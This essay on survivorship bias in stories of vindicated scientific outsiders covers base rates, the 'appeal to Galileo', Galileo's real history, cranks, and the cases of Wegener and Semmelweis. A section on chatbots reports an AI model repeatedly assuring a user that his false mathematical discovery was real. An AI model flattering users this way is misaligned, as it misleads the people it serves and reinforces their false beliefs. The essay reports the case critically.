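# Survivorship bias in stories of vindicated scientific outsiders

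## Why stories of vindicated outsiders mislead

Some well-known people in the history of science had ideas that their colleagues first dismissed and later accepted. Popular writers often retell these cases, and people who hold rejected views today cite them as a reason to take those views seriously. Most of the cases are real, but writers collect them only after the ideas have been accepted, so readers can learn almost nothing from them about how often rejected ideas are later accepted. This error, called survivorship bias, matters to any field that has to decide whether to go back to research it gave up. AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend, is a young field that already faces this question.

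A typical collection is "20 scientific breakthroughs that the experts got wrong first", which the news site Quartz published in 2026. Its entries include continental drift, germ theory, the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers, and prions (infectious proteins). The writer sees a pattern in them: a researcher, often young and without credentials, contradicts the consensus, and the experts scoff until the evidence eventually convinces them. But the list could only include rejected ideas that were later accepted, so every story has to end the same way. The writer partly acknowledges this by conceding in the introduction that rejected ideas turn out to be wrong far more often than right, but none of the twenty entries is about an idea that turned out to be wrong.

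Even with such a generous rule, the list needs padding to reach twenty. Continental drift and plate tectonics get separate entries. The writer admits that the entry on Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray images helped reveal the structure of DNA, is about a slighted person rather than a rejected idea. The writer also concedes, in the entries on Freud and acupuncture, that research has not confirmed the original theories.

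In a companion piece for Quartz, *15 things people believed were true for centuries*, Tolomia (2026) collected errors that universities once taught and stressed that these were not fringe theories. The two pieces therefore list expert views that failed and rejected views that succeeded, but neither lists rejected views that failed, which are the usual case by Quartz's own account.

More serious collections also include only outsiders who proved right. In *The Greatest “I Told You So” Moments in History*, Kaplan summarises his 2026 book, subtitled "Scientists Who Were Ridiculed, Exiled, and Imprisoned for Being Right", and concludes from it that science often suppresses bold ideas. The subtitle excludes scientists whom colleagues ridiculed for being wrong. Scholars who study resistance to discovery have chosen their cases in much the same way. For the Institute for Scientific Information's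 *More Delayed Recognition. Part 1* (1989), the editors had asked readers for publications that went unappreciated at first and later proved significant. This is a sensible way to study why good work gets overlooked, but it cannot show how much of the overlooked work was good.

### Survivorship bias, base rates and reference classes

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that survived a selection, because the rest are out of sight. Farnam Street's *Survivorship Bias* retells the classic illustration from Cicero. A believer points out to Diagoras, who denied that the gods look after people, how many sailors had prayed in a storm and lived. Diagoras replies that he sees the paintings of those who survived, and asks where the paintings of the drowned are. The drowned may have prayed just as hard, but nobody painted them, so the paintings cannot show whether prayer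 made a difference.

Diagoras wanted a base rate, which is the share of a defined group that has some property. Farnam Street's example is roulette, where a bet on one number wins one time in 38, or 2.63%, however many winners a visitor meets. For scientific outsiders, the base rate is the share of rejected ideas that experts later accept.

The base rate for a new case comes from a set of past cases, called the reference class, and choosing that set is often the hard part. "Rejected ideas" could mean manuscripts that one journal sent back or theories that most specialists opposed for a generation, and there is no reason to expect the same base rate in both.

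Scientific American's *How the Survivor Bias Distorts Reality* reports the economist Gary Smith's criticism of business books such as *Good to Great*. For that book, Jim Collins picked 11 companies out of 1,435 because their shares had beaten the market over forty years, then looked for what they had in common. Smith objects that Collins should have begun with the companies as they stood at the start of the period and chosen among them by some plausible criterion, without looking at what happened next. From 2001 to 2012, six of the eleven did worse than the market. The equivalent for science would be to list ideas when they are rejected, before anyone knows how they turn out, and then follow all of them.

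### Two questions with very different answers

Stories of vindication run together two questions:

- How many correct new ideas met rejection?
- How many rejected ideas were correct?

The share of correct new ideas that experts rejected can be high even when the share of rejected ideas that were correct is tiny. Both shares count the ideas that were correct and rejected, but the first divides that count by all correct new ideas, which are fairly few, and the second by all rejected ideas, which may be very many.

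Most of the careful evidence bears only on the first question. In *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, Campanario (2009) went through the autobiographies, lectures and interviews of Nobel laureates in the sciences. He found 19 who recalled scepticism towards the discovery that later won them the prize, and 24 who recalled trouble with editors or referees over it. This is good evidence that excellent work can meet resistance. But because he started from prizewinners, his study doesn't cover the other papers that the same editors turned down. It also doesn't settle the first question, because Campanario gathered the accounts unsystematically and warns against generalising from them to all laureates.

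The blog Nintil lists discoveries that experts rejected, mocked or ignored, and its compiler acknowledges how the cases were selected: "eventually they succeeded, this is why we know about these cases". He concludes only that if referees misjudge important papers, they probably misjudge grant proposals too, and that a funder with different judgement could pick up what they miss. The list is enough to show that experts make mistakes, but a funder who wants to search through rejected proposals also needs to know what share of them are good.

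In 1972, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that scientists are right to ignore "premature" claims, by which he meant claims that no simple series of logical steps connects to accepted knowledge. Vast numbers of false leads would otherwise overwhelm scientists, according to UC Press's summary of his argument in its description of a later volume of replies. His defence depends on what share of premature claims are correct. Ignoring them would be prudent if one in a thousand were correct, but disastrous if a third were.

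### A cohort of 1,000 rejected ideas

Well-known stories can make rejected ideas seem far more likely to be right than they are. Suppose that experts reject 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are right. Right ideas make good stories once they are accepted, and 8 of the 10 become well known. Most of the wrong ideas are forgotten, but 4 fail so spectacularly that people remember them, as physicists remember N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that turned out not to exist. Two-thirds of the remembered ideas are therefore right, compared with 1% of all the rejected ideas.

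| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became a well-known story | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Did not | 2 | 986 | 988 |
| All rejected ideas | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Someone who learns history from the stories sees only the top row. Eight of the twelve stories are vindications, so two-thirds of rejected ideas seem to be right. The true rate, in the bottom row, is 1%. The first question, how often experts reject correct ideas, has a different answer. If the same field produced 40 correct new ideas in the period, including the 10 rejected ones, then experts rejected a quarter of its correct ideas, even though 99% of what they rejected was wrong.

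The size of the distortion depends on how much more likely right ideas are than wrong ones to become stories. In this example, 8 in 10 right ideas become stories, compared with 4 in 990 wrong ones, so a right idea is 198 times as likely to become one. The odds that a rejected idea is right are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 198 gives odds of 2 to 1 that an idea in one of the stories is right.

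The calculation also shows why nobody can infer the base rate from the stories alone. In a different cohort, 200 of the 1,000 ideas might be right, with 8 right ideas and 4 wrong ones again becoming famous. The famous stories would look the same, but the base rate would be 20%. To tell the two cohorts apart, a historian would have to know how many right and wrong ideas never became famous.

The numbers are made up, but outsiders who succeeded surely do get written about more than those who failed. Farnam Street observes that few people would think of writing a biography of someone who tried, failed and stayed poor. The preference for a good story also shapes the details of the cases that do get told. Dattani (2026), in *Science isn’t a series of lucky accidents*, examined the story that penicillin began with spores drifting through Alexander Fleming's open window. Fleming first told it in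 1945, sixteen years after his original paper, and colleagues testified that the window was rarely, if ever, open. Dattani suspects that such versions last because they are enjoyable and easy to retell. The same is true of stories about a lone genius against the establishment, so their accounts of how harshly the experts behaved deserve checking too.

### Kinds of rejection and kinds of return

"Rejected" covers at least three situations. An idea is refuted if scientists have tested it and found it wrong. It is resisted if they oppose it without a decisive test, as many geologists opposed Alfred Wegener's continental drift. It is neglected if hardly anyone has noticed it. Campanario thinks neglect is the worst outcome for an author because open opposition at least draws attention and may win a few converts.

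An idea can be resisted at first and then neglected. In 1820, John Herapath sent the Royal Society a kinetic theory of gases, which explained heat by the motion of particles. According to Nintil, Humphry Davy, who soon became the Society's president, was the main obstacle to its publication there. Herapath withdrew the paper and published it elsewhere in 1821. Scientists took little notice of it for the next thirty-five years, although nobody had refuted it.

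When a neglected idea later succeeds, it shows that people failed to look. That does little to support a refuted idea, because people did look and found something wrong. Some of what the lists count as rejection is also milder than any of the three. In 1937 the journal *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's first report on the citric acid cycle, a central pathway of metabolism, because it already had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks. Another journal printed the paper within two months. Campanario also mentions a referee who rightly turned down Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect after finding mistakes in it. Laughlin went on to win a Nobel Prize.

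An idea is revived when researchers actively work on it again, whether or not it proves right. Vindication requires more, namely that the relevant experts accept the central claim they had earlier rejected. Around 1960 the psychologist James McConnell reported that flatworms keep a learned behaviour after losing their heads and growing new ones. Other laboratories struggled to replicate the training, and the field dropped the claim. Michael Levin later took it up again with modern equipment and reported that the memory does survive. Nintil includes the case but notes that the finding is still in dispute, so it counts only as a revival so far.

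The words "central claim" keep the count of vindications from being inflated. If any surviving part of a theory were enough, very few large theories would count as failures. Quartz, for example, credits Freud with a partial vindication because psychologists now accept that much mental processing is unconscious, though they have not confirmed repression, the Oedipus complex or the rest of his theory.

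### What "outsider" means

"Outsider" has three common senses in these stories. Some outsiders come from another discipline, like Wegener, a meteorologist who wrote about geology. Some work outside the usual institutions. Peter Mitchell, for example, developed his account of how cells store energy partly at a private research institute he had founded in Cornwall, and most biochemists at first rejected it. Many others were well-placed professionals who held a minority view.

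Some famous mavericks may have met less resistance than their legends suggest. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a viral list of ridiculed mavericks. He judged that two fit the pattern and two more half fit it, and concluded that only about a third of the stories held up. Robert Bakker is on the list for arguing that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, but he had learned the idea from his professor at Yale and took his doctorate at Harvard under apparently sympathetic teachers. Within seven years of his first paper, *Scientific American* was writing of a "dinosaur renaissance". Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar did suffer a damaging attack from Arthur Eddington over his work on collapsing stars, but Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli quietly took his side, and he became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 1944.

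Alexander's check was quick, relied partly on short online biographies, and covered only ten entries, so the fraction he found means little. The reference class problem is still real. Bakker's success is evidence about trained palaeontologists who side with a minority of their colleagues, not about amateurs with no allies in the field.

### Right ideas that never came back

The bias described so far makes rejected ideas look better than they are. The record also makes some rejected ideas look worse than they are, because a correct idea that nobody revived looks the same as a wrong one.

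Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 rejected ideas were right, but only 10 of those were ever accepted. A historian who followed all 1,000 and avoided every error described above would count 10 vindications and report a rate of 1%, although 3% of the ideas were right. The count of vindications is therefore only a minimum for the number of rejected ideas that were right, and the historian cannot directly tell how much higher the true number is.

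Some successful cases nearly disappeared in this way. In 1980 the US National Institutes of Health turned down Mario Capecchi's plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells because its reviewers thought the new DNA had almost no chance of finding its target. He carried on anyway, and when he reapplied with results in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." An applicant who followed such advice would have left no results to find. Katalin Karikó, whose work on messenger RNA later made a class of vaccines possible, lost her path to a professorship in 1995 after years of failed grant applications. She has said that people in that position usually leave.

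It is hard to guess how many correct ideas are lost for good. Rediscovery limits the loss, because other people can still find the same facts. James Joule, Rudolf Clausius, James Clerk Maxwell and others revived the kinetic theory thirty-five years after Herapath published, so the theory survived even though few people now know his name. Rediscovery is less likely when an idea takes years of expensive work to test, or when it depended on one stubborn person who gave up. It also takes time, so a historian who looks ten years after a rejection will miss ideas that return after thirty-five.

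## The appeal to Galileo as an argument

The appeal to Galileo is the argument that an idea deserves belief because experts reject it, as they once rejected ideas that proved right. Finocchiaro's *The Argument Form “Appeal to Galileo”* (2015) collects many examples. In a 2011 debate between US Republican presidential candidates, for instance, Rick Perry answered a question about climate science by saying that "Galileo got outvoted for a spell". Critics call the argument the Galileo gambit, a name the surgeon David Gorski thinks he coined in *The Galileo Gambit* (2005), a post on his blog Respectful Insolence.

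In its simplest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts rejected Galileo's theory, and it was right.
2. Experts reject this theory.
3. Therefore, this theory is right.

A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. The case of N-rays shows that the appeal to Galileo is invalid. Physicists rejected N-rays, so both premises are true, but the conclusion is false because N-rays do not exist.

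A defender might add that experts reject every revolutionary theory at first, and conclude that this theory must be revolutionary because experts reject it. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Experts also reject theories that are wrong, so their rejection doesn't show that a theory is revolutionary. The argument would be valid if every theory that experts reject were right, but that is impossible because many of those theories contradict one another.

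Finocchiaro thinks critics of the appeal to Galileo dismiss it too quickly, since few people who make it mean to offer a proof. He draws on Marianne Doury's study of about thirty French television debates on astrology, parapsychology and similar subjects from 1988 to 1993. The speakers argued by analogy, likening themselves to Galileo and their critics to the Inquisition, the Church court that tried him. They supported the comparison by accusing their critics of blocking progress, having unscientific motives or bullying the weak. Some wanted the audience to accept their claims, while others only asked critics to suspend judgment.

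Opponents often replied with failed discoveries, such as N-rays. Finocchiaro treats this reply as a rival analogy, which makes the dispute about whether the new theory more closely resembles Galileo's or the failures. He is right that the details matter, but comparing a theory with two famous cases ignores how common each kind of case is. If failures outnumber successes by 99 to 1, a theory that resembles both equally is still far more likely to be wrong than right.

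### How much ridicule changes the odds

An invalid argument can still supply some evidence. A wet street does make rain more likely, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. The calculation starts with the odds that an idea is right before the new evidence arrives. The next step is to ask how probable the evidence would be if the idea were right, and how probable it would be if the idea were wrong. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is:

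odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Evidence that is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false has a ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds, however striking it looks.

In the invented cohort of 1,000 rejected ideas, 10 were right, so the odds of an idea being right began at 1 to 99. Suppose that experts ridiculed all 10 of the right ideas and 900 of the 990 wrong ones. The probability of ridicule is then 100% for a right idea and about 91% for a wrong one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and improves the odds for a ridiculed idea to 1 to 90. Since 10 of the 910 ridiculed ideas were right, a ridiculed idea has about a 1.1% chance of being right, compared with 1% for the whole cohort.

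Other assumptions give other results:

| Right ideas ridiculed | Wrong ideas ridiculed | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a ridiculed idea is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 900 of 990 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 of 10 | 495 of 990 | 2 | 2% |
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 990 | 99 | 50% |
| 6 of 10 | 900 of 990 | 0.66 | 0.7% |

For ridicule to be strong evidence that an idea is right, experts would have to ridicule nearly every right idea and spare nearly every wrong one. For a ridiculed idea to have even a 50% chance of being right, they could ridicule only 10 of the 990 wrong ideas. They would have to be extremely good at telling right ideas from wrong ones, yet ridicule the right ones. The bottom row is more plausible. The science writer Michael Shermer, whom Gorski quotes, points out that many true ideas were never ridiculed. If experts ridicule right ideas less often than wrong ones, ridicule is evidence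 against an idea.

The same calculation applies to rejection. In the earlier example, experts rejected 10 of the field's 40 right ideas. Suppose the field also produced 1,000 wrong ideas, of which they rejected 990. Before experts judge it, an idea has odds of 40 to 1,000 of being right, or a chance of just under 4%. Experts reject 25% of right ideas and 99% of wrong ones, so rejection has a likelihood ratio of about 0.25 and lowers that chance to 1%. Their rejection is therefore evidence against an idea, even though they sometimes reject right ones.

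### What happened to Galileo

Galileo's own case fits the argument poorly. In 1609 and 1610 he used an improved telescope to observe mountains on the Moon, four moons circling Jupiter, and a cycle of phases on Venus like the Moon's. He complained to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that some philosophers refused even to look through it, but the leading specialists did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Galileo Galilei* (2005), Kepler praised the discoveries, and the Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirmed them and held a banquet for Galileo in 1611. By then he was chief mathematician and philosopher to the Grand Duke of Tuscany.

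Astronomers still disagreed about whether the Earth moves around the Sun, as Nicolaus Copernicus had proposed. The phases of Venus were strong evidence against Ptolemy's ancient system, in which everything circles the Earth, because they showed that Venus goes around the Sun. But the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed a compromise in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. His system predicted the same phases as Copernicus's, so observing them favored neither system over the other (a likelihood ratio of 1).

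Astronomers who preferred Brahe's system had good scientific reasons. If the Earth moved around the Sun, the stars should appear to shift over the year, but nobody could detect a shift. Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. But stars looked like small discs, and a star that looked like a disc from so far away would have to be enormous, perhaps as wide as the Earth's whole orbit. The telescopes of the time seemed to confirm that the discs were real. Nobody yet understood that they were caused by light spreading out as it passed through the telescope.

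In 1651 the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli reviewed 126 arguments about the Earth's motion, 49 for and 77 against. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (Graney, 2011) summarises them all and finds that religion played a minor part. Riccioli dismissed most of the arguments on both sides. According to *Of Mites and Men* (2018), he thought two were decisive, both against Copernicus: the size of the stars, and the absence of any sign in falling bodies or cannon shots that the Earth was rotating. The star-size argument lost its force only later in the century, when Robert Hooke and other astronomers published data suggesting that the measurements had greatly exaggerated the stars' size (*The Vatican and the Fallibility of Science*, 2024).

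The argument Galileo regarded as his proof was wrong. He thought the tides came from the Earth's daily spin combined with its motion around the Sun. The spin adds to the Earth's forward motion on one side of the globe and subtracts from it on the other. Each sea therefore speeds up and slows down every day, and Galileo supposed that this made the water slosh in its basin. This would produce one high tide a day, but most coasts have two, so he had to explain the second as a kind of rebound. It would also make the tides come at the same hours every day, but they come later each day, in step with the Moon. Kepler had already suggested that the Moon was responsible, but Galileo dismissed the idea as occult. Even a sound version of the argument would have shown only that the Earth moves, not that the Sun is at the centre.

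The Church objected to the Copernican theory partly on scriptural grounds and partly for lack of proof. In 1616 it suspended Copernicus's book pending corrections, and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine told Galileo not to defend the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bellarmine would accept a demonstrated scientific truth but regarded the Copernican system as a device for calculation. In 1633 the Inquisition convicted Galileo of "vehement suspicion of heresy" and put him under house arrest for the rest of his life.

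Critics of the appeal often object, as in Science or Not's *Persecuted prophets and maligned mavericks* (2012), that the Church persecuted Galileo and scientists did not. This is true of the trial, but it oversimplifies the history, because competent astronomers also rejected his conclusion, and they were mistaken. Finocchiaro considers it wrong for officials to silence a scientist, but thinks criticism from fellow scientists is legitimate and even necessary. A modern dissenter whom specialists criticise in print is in the position of Galileo facing Riccioli's colleagues, with no Inquisition involved.

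The dissenter also usually lacks Galileo's allies, standing and evidence. Galileo belonged to what Lindberg, in *Galileo, the Church, and the Cosmos*, describes as a small band of scientific reformers. He was famous, held a court appointment, and had published observations that his rivals repeated within about a year. His case is not comparable to that of a lone theorist who has no new observation and whose work specialists have read and found wrong.

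### Cranks, Bozo the Clown and podcasters

The American writer Martin Gardner described cranks in his book *In the Name of Science* (1952), later retitled *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science*. He wrote that they work almost entirely cut off from other researchers, think themselves geniuses and their colleagues fools, and explain rejection as persecution like Galileo's. One of his subjects was Wilhelm Reich, a psychoanalyst who believed he had discovered a life energy. Reich predicted that necessity would one day force his critics to admit that he had found "the laws of the living".

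Carl Sagan gave the best-known reply in *Broca's Brain* (1979). People laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, he wrote, "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". Anyone who cites ridicule as evidence for an idea also has to count the ridiculed people who were wrong.

In the 1990s the mathematical physicist John Baez turned Gardner's portrait into the crackpot index, a humorous system for scoring would-be revolutionaries in physics. Comparing oneself to Galileo and complaining of a modern Inquisition earns 40 points, and claiming a revolutionary theory without giving any concrete, testable prediction earns 50. Baez did not derive the scores from data, but there is a serious idea behind them. If people with wrong theories invoke Galileo more often than people with right ones, invoking him is weak evidence against a theory.

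The comparison to Galileo remains popular. In *You're probably not Galileo*, published in *The Skeptic*, Browne and Kavanagh discuss Heather Heying, a biologist and podcaster. Against medical opinion, she and her husband, Bret Weinstein, promoted ivermectin as a highly effective treatment for COVID-19 and warned that the vaccines were dangerous. In an essay, Heying likened the medical authorities to the medieval Church and her side's theories to the work of Galileo and Louis Pasteur. She also conceded that for every Pasteur there must be thousands of people whose ideas didn't work out. By that estimate, a dissenter starts with odds of thousands to one against being right and needs very strong evidence to overcome them. Browne and Kavanagh judged the evidence for ivermectin to be of low quality.

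People who defend mainstream science claim Galileo too. Finocchiaro describes an Australian group opposed to the consensus on climate change that named itself the Galileo Movement. He also describes a website defending the consensus that called the comparison "exactly backwards" because climate scientists use the methods Galileo pioneered. Since both sides can claim Galileo, invoking him does not settle the dispute.

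The appeal to Galileo may still persuade people. Richard (2026), in *The Galileo Gambit*, an essay about the French microbiologist Didier Raoult and his promotion of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, points to psychological research on why a persecuted hero is so appealing. People absorbed in a story argue with it less, and they feel more for one named person than for a statistic. But that research concerns stories in general, so it doesn't measure how much more persuasive an argument becomes when it mentions Galileo. Doury's recordings don't show this either, because she studied what the speakers said and did not test whether viewers changed their minds.

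At least one editor may have given way to the comparison with Galileo. The French immunologist Jacques Benveniste sent *Nature* evidence that a solution of antibodies still triggered a reaction in blood cells after his team had diluted it tenfold 60 or even 120 times. Finocchiaro estimates that about one molecule would be left after 24 such dilutions. The referees were unfavourable, but in 1988 the editor, John Maddox, published the paper on the understanding that investigators would then visit the laboratory. Maddox later wrote that he should have been more cautious when Benveniste telephoned to accuse the journal of suppressing a great discovery. He remembered Benveniste comparing himself to Galileo, either in that call or during the visit. Doury argues that Maddox gave way because he was afraid of looking like an inquisitor.

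### A hearing, and what would earn belief

The appeal to Galileo does refute the argument that expert rejection proves an idea false. A single rejected idea that turns out to be true is enough to refute it. Riccioli was careful and well informed, but he was wrong to reject the Earth's motion. It is equally invalid to infer that an idea is true because experts reject it.

The history also supports considering some rejected ideas. An idea with a 1% chance of being right can be worth testing if the test is cheap and success would be valuable. If a test costs $10,000 and a right answer would be worth $5 million, the expected return is $50,000. The case weakens quickly as tests become more expensive or as more ideas compete for the same laboratory. The more modest speakers in Doury's debates asked only for suspended judgment, which is compatible with giving an untested idea a 1% chance rather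 than an even one.

Giuliano Preparata, one of Benveniste's defenders, urged scientists to examine the test tubes and not to repeat the error of those who had refused to look through Galileo's telescope. Maddox's team did examine them. They watched the experiment work, but when they hid from the researchers which tubes held which dilution, the effect disappeared. Benveniste never accepted the result and increasingly saw himself as a new Galileo.

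What raises a dissenter's odds is evidence that would be unlikely if the idea were wrong. It can take several forms:

- **A new observation that others can check.** Galileo's moons of Jupiter convinced astronomers who had doubted them, because anyone with a good enough telescope could see them.
- **A risky prediction that comes true.** Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and measurements during the eclipse of 1919 agreed. A vague prediction that almost any result would satisfy has a likelihood ratio close to 1.
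- **Independent replication.** Other researchers get the same result with their own equipment, and preferably without sharing the first team's hopes.

Suppose a wrong theory has a 1 in 20 chance of passing some test by luck, while a right one is sure to pass. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises a theory's probability of being right from 1% to about 17%. Passing a second, independent test of the same kind raises it to about 80%, far more than any amount of ridicule could.

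The tests have to be independent, though, because the same mistake can produce the same false result twice. Benveniste's paper reported that laboratories in Israel, Italy and Canada had reproduced his effect. Someone who counted each laboratory as a separate test would have become almost certain of an effect that disappeared when the experiment was properly blinded in Benveniste's own laboratory.

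### Chatbots and the supply of amateur theories

Chatbots have made it easier to produce a theory and find encouragement for it. In August 2025 Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in *The New York Times* on Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto who had spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with uses ranging from code-breaking to levitation. Brooks asked the chatbot more than fifty times whether the discovery was real, and each time it reassured him. He gave up the belief after describing the work to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which rated the chance that it was real as close to zero.

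One case cannot show how common this is, but it does show how the amateur's situation has changed. Gardner's cranks worked alone and had to keep up their own confidence, whereas Brooks had a fluent chatbot that praised his work at any hour, and its answers felt to him like an outside check. Those answers were poor evidence, because a chatbot that encourages nearly every theory praises wrong theories almost as often as right ones, which gives its praise a likelihood ratio close to 1.

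A surge of weak theories lowers the base rate even if it brings some good ones. Suppose chatbots add 4,000 theories to the original 1,000 rejected ideas, and 5 of the new ones are right. The number of right ideas grows from 10 to 15, but their share falls from 1% to 0.3%. A specialist with time to check 100 ideas could once expect to find one that was right, but would now have to check more than 300.

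Dahlgren, in *The mad scientist is probably mad*, suspects that the odds have worsened for other reasons too. Much of today's research needs expensive equipment and large teams, and the average scientist is more competent than a century ago, so someone who disagrees with many of them is more likely to be wrong. Dahlgren guesses that 1 in 1,000 apparently crazy scientists might have proved to be geniuses in the twentieth century, compared with perhaps 1 in 1,000,000 today.

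Chatbots also make it harder for specialists to screen papers by their appearance. Many amateur papers used to have odd notation, missing references or pages of capital letters, so a tidy manuscript was modest evidence that its author knew the field. Because a chatbot can make any theory look tidy, specialists now have to read further into each paper before they can reject it, which leaves them less time for the few that deserve serious consideration.

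## Case histories of outsiders who were proved right

Dissenters who compare themselves to Galileo often cite more recent scientists too, such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands before examining women in labour. They also cite Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who traced stomach ulcers to a bacterium; Dan Shechtman, who discovered quasicrystals; and Katalin Karikó, who helped turn messenger RNA into a usable medicine. Experts now accept the central claim in all five cases. But the early evidence was much stronger in some than in others, some objections were sensible, and acceptance took from about three years to more than fifty.

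### Wegener and continental drift

Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and geologists had found the same fossils and similar rocks on both sides of the Atlantic. Drift could also explain why some places once had a very different climate, since a moving continent would pass through different climate zones.

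Geologists already knew about the matching fossils and had an explanation for them. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes writes in *Continental Drift* that the Austrian geologist Eduard Suess thought parts of a giant ancient continent had collapsed to form ocean floor as the Earth cooled and shrank. By the early twentieth century, two findings had weakened this theory. Measurements of gravity showed that continents float on denser material, so they could not sink and become ocean floor. Physicists had also discovered that radioactive rocks give off heat, which cast doubt on the idea of a steadily cooling Earth. Wegener explained the fossils by proposing that the continents had once touched and then moved sideways.

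The forces Wegener proposed were the weakest part of his theory. He suggested that the Earth's rotation pushed the continents away from the poles and that the pull of the Sun and Moon dragged them westward. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated in the 1920s that both forces were far too weak. Wegener also trusted measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving west by many metres a year, but the plates that carry the continents move only 3 to 10 centimetres a year.

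Many popular accounts, including the one in Quartz, say that geologists rejected continental drift because Wegener had no plausible mechanism. Oreskes calls this explanation false, because other scientists soon offered better mechanisms. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slid downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that radioactive heat periodically melted the layer beneath the continents and let them move. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that slow currents in hot rock carried the continents along, which is close to the modern view. Many geologists read Holmes and thought he had found the cause, but American opposition continued.

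Oreskes traces that opposition to how American geologists thought science should work. They believed a good geologist weighed several hypotheses against the observations, while Wegener seemed to start with one grand theory and look for support. Drift also conflicted with a model of the crust that American surveyors had used to predict gravity across the United States with great precision. The model assumed the crust was equally deep everywhere, but drifting continents would compress and thicken it in places. In 1933 the American geologists Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that, instead of drifting, the continents had once been linked by narrow land bridges that later sank. The only evidence for most of these bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain, but the idea was popular.

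The best support for Oreskes's view is the contrast with Europe, which she emphasises in her earlier book, *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999). European geologists had the same evidence and doubts about mechanism but were more receptive. The lack of a proven mechanism therefore cannot explain why Americans were so much more hostile, though it may explain why many sympathetic Europeans still regarded drift as unproven. Pellegrini (2019) finds Oreskes's account subtler than those of other historians, who blame American chauvinism more bluntly. Historians also disagree about how good the objections were. Many cite a 1926 symposium of American petroleum geologists as the turning point, and some consider its papers strong enough to have justified rejecting drift. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes both claims.

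The evidence that changed minds came from instruments and surveys that Wegener, who died in 1930, never had. In the 1950s British geophysicists studying the magnetism of old rocks found that either the continents or the magnetic poles had moved, and measurements from India and Australia soon pointed to the continents. The American geologist Harry Hess revived Holmes's idea and suggested that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward. If the sea floor was spreading, it should carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, because lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools and the field reverses from time to time. The US Navy had paid for large surveys of the sea floor for military reasons, and by 1966 their data had confirmed the stripes. Within two years geologists had a theory of moving plates that covered the whole globe.

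Wegener was an outsider to geology, but he was a trained scientist who had written a textbook on the atmosphere, and he had allies among geologists. Jeffreys's calculations ruled out the forces Wegener had proposed to move the continents, but no test had shown that the continents stayed still.

### Semmelweis and childbed fever

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on alternate days. Medical students trained in the first clinic and midwives in the second. Between 1841 and 1846 about 10% of mothers in the first clinic died, mostly of childbed fever, compared with about 4% in the second.

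Semmelweis, a physician in the first clinic, found his main clue in March 1847, when his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. Kolletschka's body showed the same kind of damage as the mothers' bodies. Doctors and students often came to the ward straight from dissecting corpses, while midwives did not. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors were carrying corpse particles on their hands, and from the middle of May he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

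The clinic's death rate fell from 18.3% in April and 12.2% in May to 2.2% in June, 1.2% in July and 1.9% in August. These months alone are weaker evidence than they look, because the rate had also been below 4% from January to March, before the washing began. The results for 1848 are much more convincing. About 1.3% of mothers in the first clinic died that year, about the same as in the midwives' clinic, and in two of the months nobody died.

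Semmelweis then made the much broader claim that decaying animal matter caused every case of childbed fever, while most doctors thought the disease had many causes. His critics pointed to outbreaks in places where nobody dissected corpses. He replied that the matter could also come from a living patient's festering wound, or from decaying tissue inside the mother herself. This last possibility made his theory hard to refute, because it could explain almost any case that had no outside source. He was also wrong about the cause. Childbed fever is a bacterial infection, and healthy people can carry the bacteria too. But he was right that doctors were spreading the disease and that washing prevented it.

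Friends announced Semmelweis's results in medical journals in 1847 and 1848, but he published no paper of his own on them until 1858 and no book until 1861. Many doctors therefore learned of his work second-hand and thought he blamed corpses alone for childbed fever. After the book was poorly received, he wrote open letters accusing prominent obstetricians of murder.

In Science-Based Medicine's *The case of John Lykoudis revisited*, David Gorski cites the surgeon and historian Sherwin Nuland, who suggested that Semmelweis might have fared better if he had explained himself well and antagonised fewer people. Gorski also notes that English doctors received Semmelweis's findings more favourably than Continental doctors did. His manner may have had little to do with that difference, because many British doctors already believed that childbed fever was contagious.

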